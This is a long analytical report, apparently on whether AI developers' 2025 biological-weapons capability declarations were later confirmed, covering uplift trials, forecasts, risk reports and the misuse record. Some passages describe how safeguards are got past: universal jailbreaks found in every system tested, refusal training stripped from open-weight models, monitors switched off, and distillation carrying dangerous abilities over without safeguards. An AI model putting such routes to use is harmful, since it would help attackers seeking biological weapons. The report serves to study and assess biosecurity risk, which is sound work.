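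The trial was not wholly independent of the companies. The developers' Frontier Model Forum was one of three funders and had a representative on the advisory board, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped with design and operations. It is hard to say which way this would bias the result, because a finding of no uplift helps sales but makes a company's warnings look exaggerated. Blind judging and advance registration leave little room for bias in counting the results, and the funders had no authority over the design.

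According to METR, one of whose researchers was a senior author, the trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. People able to run it were scarcer than money, since it took a team of four over a year. Companies released four new leading models during the eight weeks of laboratory work alone. A trial like this can therefore hardly inform a new declaration, though it can check an old one.

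### What forecasters expected

While the trial was under way, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions of its results. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the answers of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median respondent expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to finish the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

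The virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters came closest, at about 8% and 16%. With only 17 virologists, the differences between groups are noisy, but the virologists may have overestimated beginners because specialists forget how many small things can go wrong. The virologists did better than the other groups at forecasting the relative effect of the models. Their medians imply that models would multiply the success rate by only about 1.3, close to the trial's pooled estimate, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling.

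At about the time of the declarations, the median informed outsider in these forecasts also expected models to more than double novices' success in the lab. The companies' doubt was therefore an ordinary opinion. The trial gave people reason to revise that opinion, but nobody had the results until months after the declarations.

Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, this time knowing the results. Their median fell to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it.

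Respondents then had to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the model group and only 5% of the internet group succeeded. This fivefold uplift would be a result far above any yet observed in the laboratory, but it raised their median estimate of the outbreak risk only from 0.3% to 0.7%. The increase was probably modest because the definition includes laboratory accidents, which have little to do with novices, and because success at the core tasks is still a long way from an attack. Even so, an extra 0.4 percentage points of risk of a disaster with 100,000 deaths is 400 expected deaths in a single year.

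### Novices at a computer

A second large study, using models from the same period, produced an apparently opposite result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems that people can solve at a computer. The team came from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, among others. Ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program, and most of them did one long computing task each, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

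Novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Even the low end of that interval is well above 1, which would mean no effect. Models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a large difference that makes the success rate roughly 3.4 times as high.

The novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests for which the team had expert results. The experts could search the internet but not use AI.

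| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | not given here | 25.3% | 32.5% |

The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so some of the novices' lead may be due to extra time if they took longer. Models working alone often did better than novices using them. They scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test and 60.5% on LAB-Bench, where novices with models scored 42.2%. In those cases the novices mostly added errors. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

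The exception among the eight task sets was a long virus design exercise, in which novices scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them. All participants received the key scientific paper in advance, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage because nobody had to search for the right source. If so, a good part of the uplift in the other task sets came from finding information quickly, which is how Gopal and colleagues explained the danger in 2023. The evidence is weak because the organisers accidentally omitted part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

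Refusals were otherwise little trouble, as about 90% of the participants with models reported no difficulty with safeguards.

These results are strong evidence for the narrow reading of Amodei's forecast, which concerns only knowledge, but much weaker evidence about the declarations. Opus 4 came out halfway through the study, and only 11% of participants used it. The novices got most of their help from models that the companies had not declared, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Because models below the companies' thresholds already gave large uplift on on-screen tasks, such uplift cannot by itself show that Opus 4 or ChatGPT Agent was above them.

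### Ten people at Los Alamos

A much smaller study at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, points towards uplift. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein, a routine exercise that takes about three days. Five used only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model older than o3.

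Three of the five people with the model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with the model had succeeded. Romero-Severson and colleagues report a total of three for the group without it, but their description of the two attempts adds up to two.

If the model made no difference, chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the results are consistent with uplift but that the study was too small to establish it.

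They also argue, more radically, that people differ so much in aptitude and motivation that trials of this kind should not aim for statistical significance at all, and should instead record in detail where people get stuck and why. The Active Site trial supports only part of their argument. Its headline test was disappointing for the reason they give, since only nine of the 153 participants finished, but randomising that many people did rule out a very large effect, which observation alone could not have done. The detailed records were just as valuable, because they let other researchers find out why the models had failed to help.

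### Why screen and bench disagree

The screen study and the Active Site trial used similar novices and many of the same models, yet accuracy more than tripled in the screen study, while the Active Site trial found a gain of perhaps 40%. Part of the explanation is that a novice can copy the model's answer to an exam question but has to carry out a lab procedure by hand, and the answer doesn't give them steadier hands or practice at recognising a sick cell. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because it shows people what to do.

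Exam questions are also written by experts, who use technical language and include the relevant facts. A beginner with a failed experiment may not know which facts are relevant, or even that anything has failed. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is why models can impress experts and outscore them in tests but still disappoint novices. In *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, a November 2026 post, OpenAI similarly criticizes earlier tests for relying on charts and images chosen for scientific papers, whereas routine laboratory work is full of ambiguous pictures and conflicting observations. At Los Alamos, for example, an earlier version of ChatGPT with video and audio kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none.

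Mistakes also do more damage in the lab than in an exam, where a wrong answer loses one mark. A wrong choice early in an experiment can waste a week and make everything after it useless.

The details do not fit very well with many sceptics' expectation that tacit knowledge would be the barrier. More than half the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Anthropic had seen something similar in its own small trial in 2024. The models did worst at DNA assembly, which starts with a problem that people solve entirely on a computer.

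Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, investigated that problem with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND by reading the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They found that only 29 people in the model group began their last attempt at DNA assembly with a plan that could have worked. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 who requested materials had requested the correct ones, but only 12 succeeded, so most of the failures seemed to have happened at the bench. Many of the 56, however, had requested several materials, of which only some were right, and then used the wrong ones. The success rate among the 29 was 41%, about twice the rate among the 56.

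The models had often given wrong advice, so Rodriguez and colleagues think the trial partly measured errors in mid-2025 models rather than a permanent limit on what text can teach. They found that the 2026 models no longer made several of these errors and handled badly written questions better.

In this reanalysis, poor AI advice explains some of the failures previously blamed on poor lab skills. Lab skills still explain a fair share, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. If perfect advice had given all 60 people a workable plan and they had succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 would have finished the task, or 32%, compared with 18% of the internet group. That uplift of about 1.75 is optimistic, because the people who got the plan right despite poor advice were probably more skilled than the rest. Better models could make the gain in lab work much larger than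 it was in 2025 and still leave it smaller than the gain in on-screen tasks.

### Newer models and more skilled users

The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than those in the trial, so its result is a poor guide to what a novice could do today. Repeating the trial is the obvious next step, but nobody appears to have published a repeat, and in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work. After seeing the first results, the forecasters expected only 7% of the model group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. Most of them had overestimated the models in 2025 and may now be underestimating them, since the corrected errors in DNA assembly alone are a reason to expect more successes.

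Recent studies bring newer models closer to real experiments, but do not involve novices. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes work with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, in which GPT-5 proposed improvements to a standard laboratory method over several rounds of real experiments. This tested the quality of the model's ideas, not what a beginner could do with them. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), an October test of how well models plan DNA assembly, checks the plans with a simulator and acknowledges that it does not directly measure whether models improve results in the lab.

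There seems to be no published wet-lab trial with experts either. METR expects such trials to be substantially harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define. They may still matter more than trials with novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, suggests that specialists in neighbouring fields can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists in the field itself mainly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. The seven experts who tried ChatGPT Agent for OpenAI likewise expected people with some laboratory experience to benefit most. Lacking manual skills held back the Active Site novices, but a trained chemist or a biologist from another field already has them, so AI's benefit to these people in the laboratory might be closer to its benefit on computer-based tasks. Partly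 trained people could therefore be the first whom AI makes newly capable, but no trial has yet tested them in a laboratory.

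## Whether the provisional declarations were later confirmed

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that it would keep testing the model and might lift the ASL-3 protections if the model proved to be below the threshold. It still could not tell whether this was the case in February 2026, when it wrote in its *Risk Report* (2026), a review of the catastrophic risks from all its models, that it had "significant uncertainty" about how much risk Opus 4 and its successors posed.

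It gave three reasons: it did not know who the attackers would be or how skilled they were, experts disagreed about how much tacit knowledge matters, and it could test models only on stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. None of these depends much on the model, so a newer one with better scores would not change them. Only experiments with people, ideally beginners working in a laboratory, could do much to resolve the disagreement about tacit knowledge.

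### Opus 4 as the yardstick

Since that release, Anthropic has required ASL-3 safeguards for any model whose general capabilities match or exceed those of Opus 4. It compares models by their scores on automated tests and saves its uplift trials, which are more expensive, for weaker models whose level is in doubt. The February report therefore lists Opus 4's 2025 results under Claude Opus 4.6 for both the planning trial and Deloitte's expert questioning.

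If Anthropic cannot rule out that Opus 4 is over the threshold, it cannot rule that out for a more capable model either. But applying this reasoning to more models does not show that any of them is over the threshold. By February, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 all had ASL-3 protection because they were at least as capable as a model whose own status nobody had established.

Skipping the trial also makes sense as a business decision. In the invented cost example, safeguards were worth their cost if the probability that a model was over the threshold was above 2%. The Active Site trial lowered the invented estimate for mid-2025 models from 45% to between 10% and 24%, which is still above 2%. A result like that is no use to a company deciding whether to keep its classifiers on, but it is very useful for judging whether the 2023 forecast came true.

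Automated scores kept rising. Opus 4 had passed Anthropic's 80% mark on only one of the two long virology tasks, but by February 2026 the company's best models had reached 89% and 91%. Opus 4.6 also beat the human baseline in all four parts of LAB-Bench that Anthropic uses, which Opus 4 had not done. The results that had been inconclusive for Opus 4 now mostly agreed, though all of these tests were done on a computer.

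The test scores also did not map neatly onto the safety levels. Anthropic kept Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast model, under ASL-2, although it scored 76% on the first virology task, much closer to Opus 4's 83% than to Sonnet 4's 55%.

In the same month, Anthropic changed its policy, making the original question less pressing. Until then, it had to decide which safety level each model required. Anthropic explained in April that under version 3 of the policy it must still say whether a model has crossed a threshold, but may go into less detail where it already has the necessary safeguards, because the answer is "less load-bearing" for its overall assessment of risk.

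### From "hard to be confident" to "we judge"

Anthropic now calls the lower threshold CB-1. Its definition follows CBRN-3's but leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, because materials, rather than knowledge, are the main obstacle to making them. Anthropic's wording about this threshold became firmer over 2026.

| Date and model | Anthropic's words | What they claim |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025, Claude Opus 4 | "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" | May have crossed |
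| February 2026, Opus 4 and later models | "significant uncertainty" | May have crossed |
| April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview | "hard to be confident" whether a model passes | May have crossed |
| June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 | "We therefore treat Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities" | Acting as if it has crossed |
| July 2026, Claude Opus 5 | "we treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities" | Acting as if it has crossed |
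| Later in 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 | "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities" | Has crossed |

Anthropic did not make Mythos Preview, the first of a more powerful class of Claude models, generally available. It wrote that the model's test results were "consistent with" a model that gives specific, actionable information and may save even experts substantial time. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because the results could also be consistent with a model that does little for a beginner. Anthropic drew no conclusion about whether the model met the threshold, but applied its classifiers anyway.

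Two months later Anthropic made the default explicit. It gave three grounds for treating Mythos 5 as a CB-1 model: the opinions of experts who had questioned it, a team exercise with biologists, and its strong performance compared with earlier models that the company had not been able to clear. Together, these would lead Anthropic to classify the model as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". The third ground makes the old doubt about Opus 4 and its successors part of the case for classifying a new model.

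In his essay that month, Amodei still described the biological risks as future ones, which he is unlikely to have done if he believed his company had demonstrated them.

The claim about Mythos 5.1 is the first in the series worded as a finding. Anthropic said it meant that the model "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". This is weaker than the definition of CB-1, which requires significant help and covers deployment as well as production. The claim also appears in the summary of the system card, where companies tend to simplify. Outside reviewers who examined the evidence for Mythos 5.1 still described Anthropic as treating its models as CB-1. One changed verb is weak evidence that the company moved from precaution to demonstration, although it does show that Anthropic had become more comfortable with the stronger statement.

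A second Risk Report came out between these documents, on 14 August. Anthropic rated the risk from both known and novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about the novel ones, according to the trading platform Webull. It also changed its February rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low". The company made this correction because it had found a gap in its safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, so the change is not new evidence of dangerous ability.

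### New trials, but with biologists

Anthropic ran more trials with people after May 2025, but the participants were PhD-level biologists without a background in weapons or defence. These trials therefore do not repeat the 2025 planning trial or test the people CB-1 describes.

Participants had to write a complete protocol for a difficult, already published virology procedure. In a trial of Claude Opus 4.5, ten people with the model scored 1.97 times as high as eleven with only the internet. Anthropic then ran the exercise with six people using only the internet, ten using Opus 4.6 and twelve using Mythos Preview. The Mythos Preview group earned 0.64 of the available marks and the internet group 0.37, an uplift of about 1.7. This result is sometimes reported with 33 participants, but that figure includes five runs in which the model worked alone, so 28 people took part.

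The ratio was lower for Mythos Preview than for Opus 4.5, although Mythos Preview is the stronger model. With control groups of six and eleven, a ratio says a lot about who happened to be in the control group. The number of fatal mistakes is more informative. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the whole procedure. Anthropic reported these averages:

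| Group | People or runs | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The company had said that it would consider an average below 1.8 critical failures notable, and no group came near that. The best protocol had two critical failures, and nobody produced a complete one. The Opus 4.6 group had more critical failures than the Opus 4.5 group, despite having the newer model. It had three days instead of four for its 16 hours of work, which may explain some of this, but a difference of one failure in the wrong direction also suggests that results from groups of ten are noisy.

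A drop from 6.6 failures to 4.3 can make a fully successful plan much more likely. If the 18 hurdles were equally hard and independent of each other, a biologist with Opus 4.6 would clear all of them about 0.03% of the time, and one with Mythos Preview about 0.7% of the time, which is 27 times as often. At Anthropic's own mark of 1.8 failures, the chance would be 15%. These figures are only illustrative because real mistakes cluster in the same people, but they show how a model can become far more useful while every plan in a trial still fails.

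The model did about as well in its five runs without a person as the twelve biologists did with its help. If a PhD adds so little to the written plan, a beginner with the same model might produce one nearly as good. That would be evidence for the narrow reading of Amodei's forecast, which concerns knowledge. But Anthropic emphasised that even experts face a wide gap between having a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

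More than a dozen specialists also questioned Mythos Preview and graded its help from 0 to 4, where 2 meant specific, actionable information that saves an expert meaningful time. Anthropic had decided that a median of 2 or more would be a meaningful signal of CB-1 ability, and the median was exactly 2. Of the company's evaluations, this comes closest to a pre-set test of the lower threshold that a model passed. But the grade measures time saved for an expert, and Anthropic described the ability to give expert-level guidance as a necessary condition for CB-1, so the result does not by itself establish CB-1 ability.

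Several specialists had found that the model helps most where the user knows least. One specialist cautioned that people outside their own field are also worse at noticing the model's mistakes, and this applies even more to novices.

Anthropic also changed its baseline, and now measures uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023, when models were much weaker. This baseline suits a test of the 2023 forecast quite well, because an ordinary internet search in 2026 can return AI-written answers. However, the change means the newer expert judgements are not directly comparable with the 2025 ratios.

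### A higher threshold and a different default

Anthropic's second threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. In the version that applied to Mythos Preview, a model crossed it if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic admitted in April that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such teams significant help by making them more productive in general. It said it had not meant this and would probably change the text.

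By June the definition of CB-2 had changed so that a model crosses the threshold only if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose skills are the main barrier to developing novel weapons. A well-resourced team would have to be able to use the model to complete a whole project that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not meet this definition, though it called the judgement "much less clear and obvious" than before and placed the model near the threshold.

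The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might have crossed the threshold came from a harmless exercise. Six PhD biologists, each paired with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence for a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Three were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI.

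Six teams is a small sample. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places one time in five, so the result fits Anthropic's suggestion that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But no team worked without the model, so the generalists may instead have done well because of their partners or because the task rewarded broad knowledge. The 72.5 days is also the graders' estimate, not a measurement.

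As evidence against Mythos 5 having crossed the threshold, Anthropic cited its failure to produce many ideas that experts considered new and its poor strategic judgement. The model often noticed flaws in a plan but carried it out anyway. Five three-person teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a heavy user of language models, tried to write catastrophic scenarios with its help. They reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, with the least in acquiring and producing the agent, and graders found critical gaps in every plan.

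The new wording probably decided the outcome. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could likely speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". That seems to count as significant help. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) objected that the new text covers only the replacement of experts and ignores other ways a model could help. He now expects AI companies to change a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and would rather they kept to it.

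In its defence, Anthropic had announced the change before publishing its Mythos 5 results, and an older version of its policy had used a similar standard, in which a model lifts a team of new PhDs to the level of a world-class state programme. It also went beyond what the threshold required by launching Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology queries blocked (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*). *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* takes this as evidence that companies make many of their real decisions in the grey area below a threshold. It proposes defining warning levels there, based on how far a model removes particular bottlenecks.

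Anthropic now treats a model as over the CB-1 threshold when it is unsure, but it treated Mythos 5 as under CB-2 despite being unsure. The May 2025 policy cleared only models that were "sufficiently far below" a threshold, so it would not have cleared a model near the border. The absence of a CB-2 declaration is therefore less reassuring than the absence of a CBRN-3 declaration was in 2025.

### Outside reviews

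The reviewers of Mythos 5.1, who worked only from public evidence, agreed with Anthropic that the model probably does not cross CB-2. But they criticized how heavily Anthropic's conclusion depended on the impressions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten for some exercises and only three for the model's help with chemical weapons.

The reviewers also suspected that one automated test understated what the model could do. The test involves analysing and designing RNA sequences, and Anthropic compares the models with 57 skilled people who were asked to spend no more than two to three hours on it. They estimated that a person's time cost two to ten times as much as the computing allowance the model received. Mythos 5 had already matched the best human candidates under a similar allowance, so a model with a larger one might have clearly beaten them.

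Their main objection was that Anthropic had let outside testers check an early version of Mythos 5.1 for other dangers, such as the model acting on its own, but had disclosed no similar check for chemical and biological weapons. They said a SecureBio report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report describes how an assessor with access to the unpublished data could do such a check. SecureBio knows the subject as well as anyone, but it would not be a complete outsider because it helped build several of Anthropic's tests.

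Outsiders have reviewed other parts of Anthropic's reports. METR (2026) reviewed the February Risk Report's section on AI that automates research, then updated its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can request an external review of these reports, but thezvi noted that it did not request one for the August report.

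All of this scrutiny went to the higher threshold or to other risks. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 understandably took the CB-1 classification as given, since the safeguards were already in place and nobody was arguing for their removal. That leaves no outside check on the question Anthropic could not answer in May 2025.

### OpenAI's precaution

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, three weeks after ChatGPT Agent, it again treated the new model as High in biology as a precaution.

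Scores on the protocol questions, where ChatGPT Agent had trailed the experts, then rose only slowly. GPT-5.3 Codex, a 2026 model, answered 43.8% correctly, just above the median expert and well below the experts' consensus answers. This result would not let OpenAI withdraw the High label, but it also does not show that the company was right to apply it.

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was applying the same reasoning to cyber risk. It slowed the release of its Astra model because it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This is not evidence about biological risk, but it suggests that precautionary declarations had become a regular practice at OpenAI and were not a one-off response to ChatGPT Agent.

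### Did later evidence upgrade the first declaration?

Someone who thinks the provisional declarations were later confirmed can cite the firmer wording, the rising scores, the median grade of 2 and the generalists who beat the specialists. The number of declared models does not belong with this evidence, because once a company treats every leading model as over the threshold by default, another declaration hardly depends on what the model can do. Suppose, in the invented example, that Anthropic now declares 95% of models clearly below the threshold, 99% of those near it and all of those over it. A declaration would then raise an observer's estimate of the chance that a model is over the threshold from 20% to only 20.6%, compared with 45% under the 2025 rule. For the newer models, an observer has to look at the evidence directly.

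That evidence makes it considerably more likely that Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 are over CB-1 than that Opus 4 was. Both models date from the period Amodei's forecast covered. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the models had stopped making several of the errors that misled novices in the Active Site trial, which gives some reason to expect better results in the lab. But the new human evidence comes from people with doctorates who worked on paper, and it supports a claim about knowledge much better than one about whole weapons.

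Results from a later, stronger model cannot show what Opus 4 could do. The only substantial new evidence about novices and models of its generation came from the Active Site trial, and it pointed toward lower uplift. Anthropic knew of this result. According to thezvi, the August Risk Report cites the trial's estimate of a 1.42-fold gain. The Opus 4 declaration therefore stayed in place by default. Later evidence neither confirmed it nor led Anthropic to withdraw it, and by 2026 the company's decisions no longer depended on what Opus 4 could do.

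A new trial could still reduce the uncertainty. Researchers would need about 320 people in each of two groups, instead of the 77 and 76 in Active Site's trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate at which the internet group finished the core tasks. At Active Site's cost per participant, the new trial would cost roughly $8 million. If it tested a 2026 model and found no significant gain, an observer who had put the chance of a doubling at 20% should lower it to about 5%. That would still be above the 2% break-even point, so Anthropic would keep its classifiers on whatever the result.

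## The record of misuse and the absence of an attack

No government or major news organisation appears to have reported a biological attack involving AI help by the start of December 2026. The latest authoritative statement came on 13 October from Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. According to CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026), he said that AI had the potential to help people make destructive bioweapons, but that this had not yet happened. The only evidence for the seven weeks after his speech is the lack of such reports.

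Many people want to carry out attacks, and some want biological weapons in particular. McCallum called a terrorist attack in Britain "highly likely", and *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) reported his warning that terrorists already exploit AI to improve their ability to attack. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report from July, said that hostile states and non-state actors remain interested in using biological material for malicious purposes. Its example was epibatidine, a toxin found in samples from the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny, and it drew no link between that case and AI.

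The record is more reliable for large, obvious attacks than for small or failed ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on misuse of its models, points out that a deliberate release of chikungunya, a virus that mosquitoes already spread, would be hard to tell from a natural outbreak. Anthropic also wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be using its platform to develop biological weapons. Until then, outsiders had to rely on academics, journalists, governments and international organisations, who cannot read a chatbot's logs.

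### Eighteen months without an attack

About 18 months passed between the release of Claude Opus 4 and the start of December 2026. If large attacks happen independently at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is e^(−*rt*). The rates below are invented, because nobody knows the real rate.

| Assumed rate of large attacks | Chance of none in 18 months | Years without an attack before the evidence favours 0.02 a year by 20 to 1 |
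|---|---|---|
| 0.02 a year (AI makes no difference) | 97% | – |
| 0.04 a year (AI doubles the rate) | 94% | 150 |
| 0.06 a year (AI triples the rate) | 91% | 75 |
| 0.5 a year (AI makes attacks frequent) | 47% | 6 |

For someone who thought it equally likely that AI had doubled the rate of attacks or left it unchanged, the lack of an attack would lower the chance of a doubling only from 50% to 49%. For someone who gave equal odds to rates of 0.02 and 0.5 attacks a year, it would lower the chance of the higher rate from 50% to 33%. The lack of an attack is therefore evidence against predictions of frequent attacks, but almost no evidence against a modest rise in a rare event. It would be even weaker evidence if the starting rate were lower, which is possible, since forecasters in the Active Site study put the chance of a catastrophic human-caused outbreak in 2028 at only 0.3%.

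None of the prominent warnings of 2023 gave an attack rate, whether near 0.5 a year or not. Amodei wrote about who would have the technical capability, and Soice and colleagues about how accessible dangerous viruses would become. The months without an attack count only against those who turned these warnings into predictions of imminent attacks.

Even for them, 18 months overstates the time in which an attack could have happened. An attacker who began work on the day Opus 4 came out and needed a year to prepare could not have struck before late May 2026. Only the last six months would then count, and at a rate of 0.5 attacks a year, the chance of no attack in that time would be 78%.

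Plots would be a better test, because people plan attacks much more often than they carry them out. If police worldwide normally exposed one amateur biological plot every two years and AI tripled that rate, the chance of seeing no plots in 18 months would fall from 47% to 11%, a difference large enough to learn from. But many arrests never become public, and investigators may not find out or disclose whether a suspect used a chatbot. If the public learned of only three plots in ten, the chances would be 80% and 51%. The public record of plots is too incomplete to support even this test with confidence.

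### Safeguards as a rival explanation

Amodei's forecast assumed that appropriate guardrails would be missing, but the 2025 declarations put guardrails on the models most likely to fulfil it. Because capabilities and safeguards changed together, the absence of an attack could mean either that the models were not much use to attackers or that they were dangerous and the safeguards worked.

If safeguards are effective, the absence of an attack cannot refute even the boldest forecast. If unprotected models would have raised the rate of large attacks from 0.02 to 0.5 a year, and safeguards prevented nine in ten of the extra attacks, the remaining rate would be about 0.07 a year. The chance of 18 months without a large attack would then be 90%, against 97% if AI made no difference, and the two cases would be almost impossible to tell apart. Anthropic and OpenAI cannot take credit for the absence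 of attacks either, since we would expect the same if their classifiers had never had a real attacker to stop.

Some barriers, such as screening customers who order synthetic DNA, do not depend on AI companies. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) notes, however, that the British guidance on this screening is voluntary.

The safeguards can explain the absence of an attack only if attackers could not get round them or go elsewhere. The best public evidence on this comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that had tested more than 30 advanced systems by the end of 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, reports that its experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. Some systems had become much harder to break, though. The experts needed ten minutes to get one model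 to answer requests about biological misuse, but more than seven hours and a new technique for another model released six months later. AISI expected a novice to take far longer.

That improvement was limited to certain developers and certain subjects. AISI found that some very recent systems could be broken with basic, publicly available jailbreaks, and that more capable models were hardly better protected than weaker ones. It concluded that a safeguard's strength depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into it. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which tests how models respond to biological requests at increasing levels of risk, also reports huge variation between models, with the strongest protection in a handful of closed ones. A would-be attacker whom Claude or ChatGPT refused in 2026 could therefore try other assistants, so Amodei's condition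 was only partly met.

### Open-weight models as a test

The clearest example is models whose weights are public. AISI reported that basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's training to refuse, that users can switch off separate monitoring models, and that developers cannot fix weaknesses in copies they no longer control. Gopal and colleagues predicted in 2023 that releasing the weights of future models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, so these models are also a direct test of that forecast.

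AISI's December 2025 report used outside data on general ability to estimate that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. In AISI's own later tests of hacking skill, two open models from 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

If open models also lag by four to ten months in biology, they caught up with Opus 4 between September 2025 and March 2026. By December 2026, people would have had roughly 8 to 14 months with a model as capable as the first one Anthropic declared, without safeguards that its developer could enforce. At a rate of 0.5 large attacks a year, the chance of none in that time is between 56% and 72%. At 0.04 a year, it is at least 95%. The absence of a large attack in those months is therefore mild evidence against the boldest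 reading of the warnings. It is better evidence than the absence of attacks by Claude users, because the classifiers cannot explain it.

The test has two weak points. AISI measured the later gap on hacking, and a model can be good at hacking while knowing less biology, especially if its developer left dangerous material out of the training data. AISI saw early signs that such filtering can prevent harmful abilities without damaging useful ones. In October 2026 it examined open models that work with proteins and found that the filtering was effective but might not survive further training. On the other hand, the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study more than tripled their accuracy, mostly with models that no company had declared, so an open model would not have to equal Opus 4 to help with biological knowledge.

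The second weakness is that misuse of open models is hard to observe. AISI noted that once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run copies on private systems beyond monitoring. Anthropic can search its own records for suspicious biologists, but nobody can do that for a model running on someone's own computer. A failed attempt with an open model would probably leave no public trace unless the police happened to find it.

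Anthropic offered a reason why open models might become dangerous even if their developers take no interest in biology. It said that seven laboratories based in China had covertly collected answers from Claude to train their own models, a practice called distillation. In its own experiments, distillation could help a model gain dangerous biological abilities even when few of the collected answers concerned biology, and Claude's safeguards did not carry over to the new model. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, because the laboratories it accuses are its competitors. Still, the finding is plausible, since general reasoning contributes to almost everything a model does.

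AISI calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", which governments can use to prepare. On this view, the safeguards on declared models could postpone misuse by some months but were never likely to prevent it indefinitely. For models at the level of Opus 4, those months have probably passed.

### Eleven months without blocking classifiers

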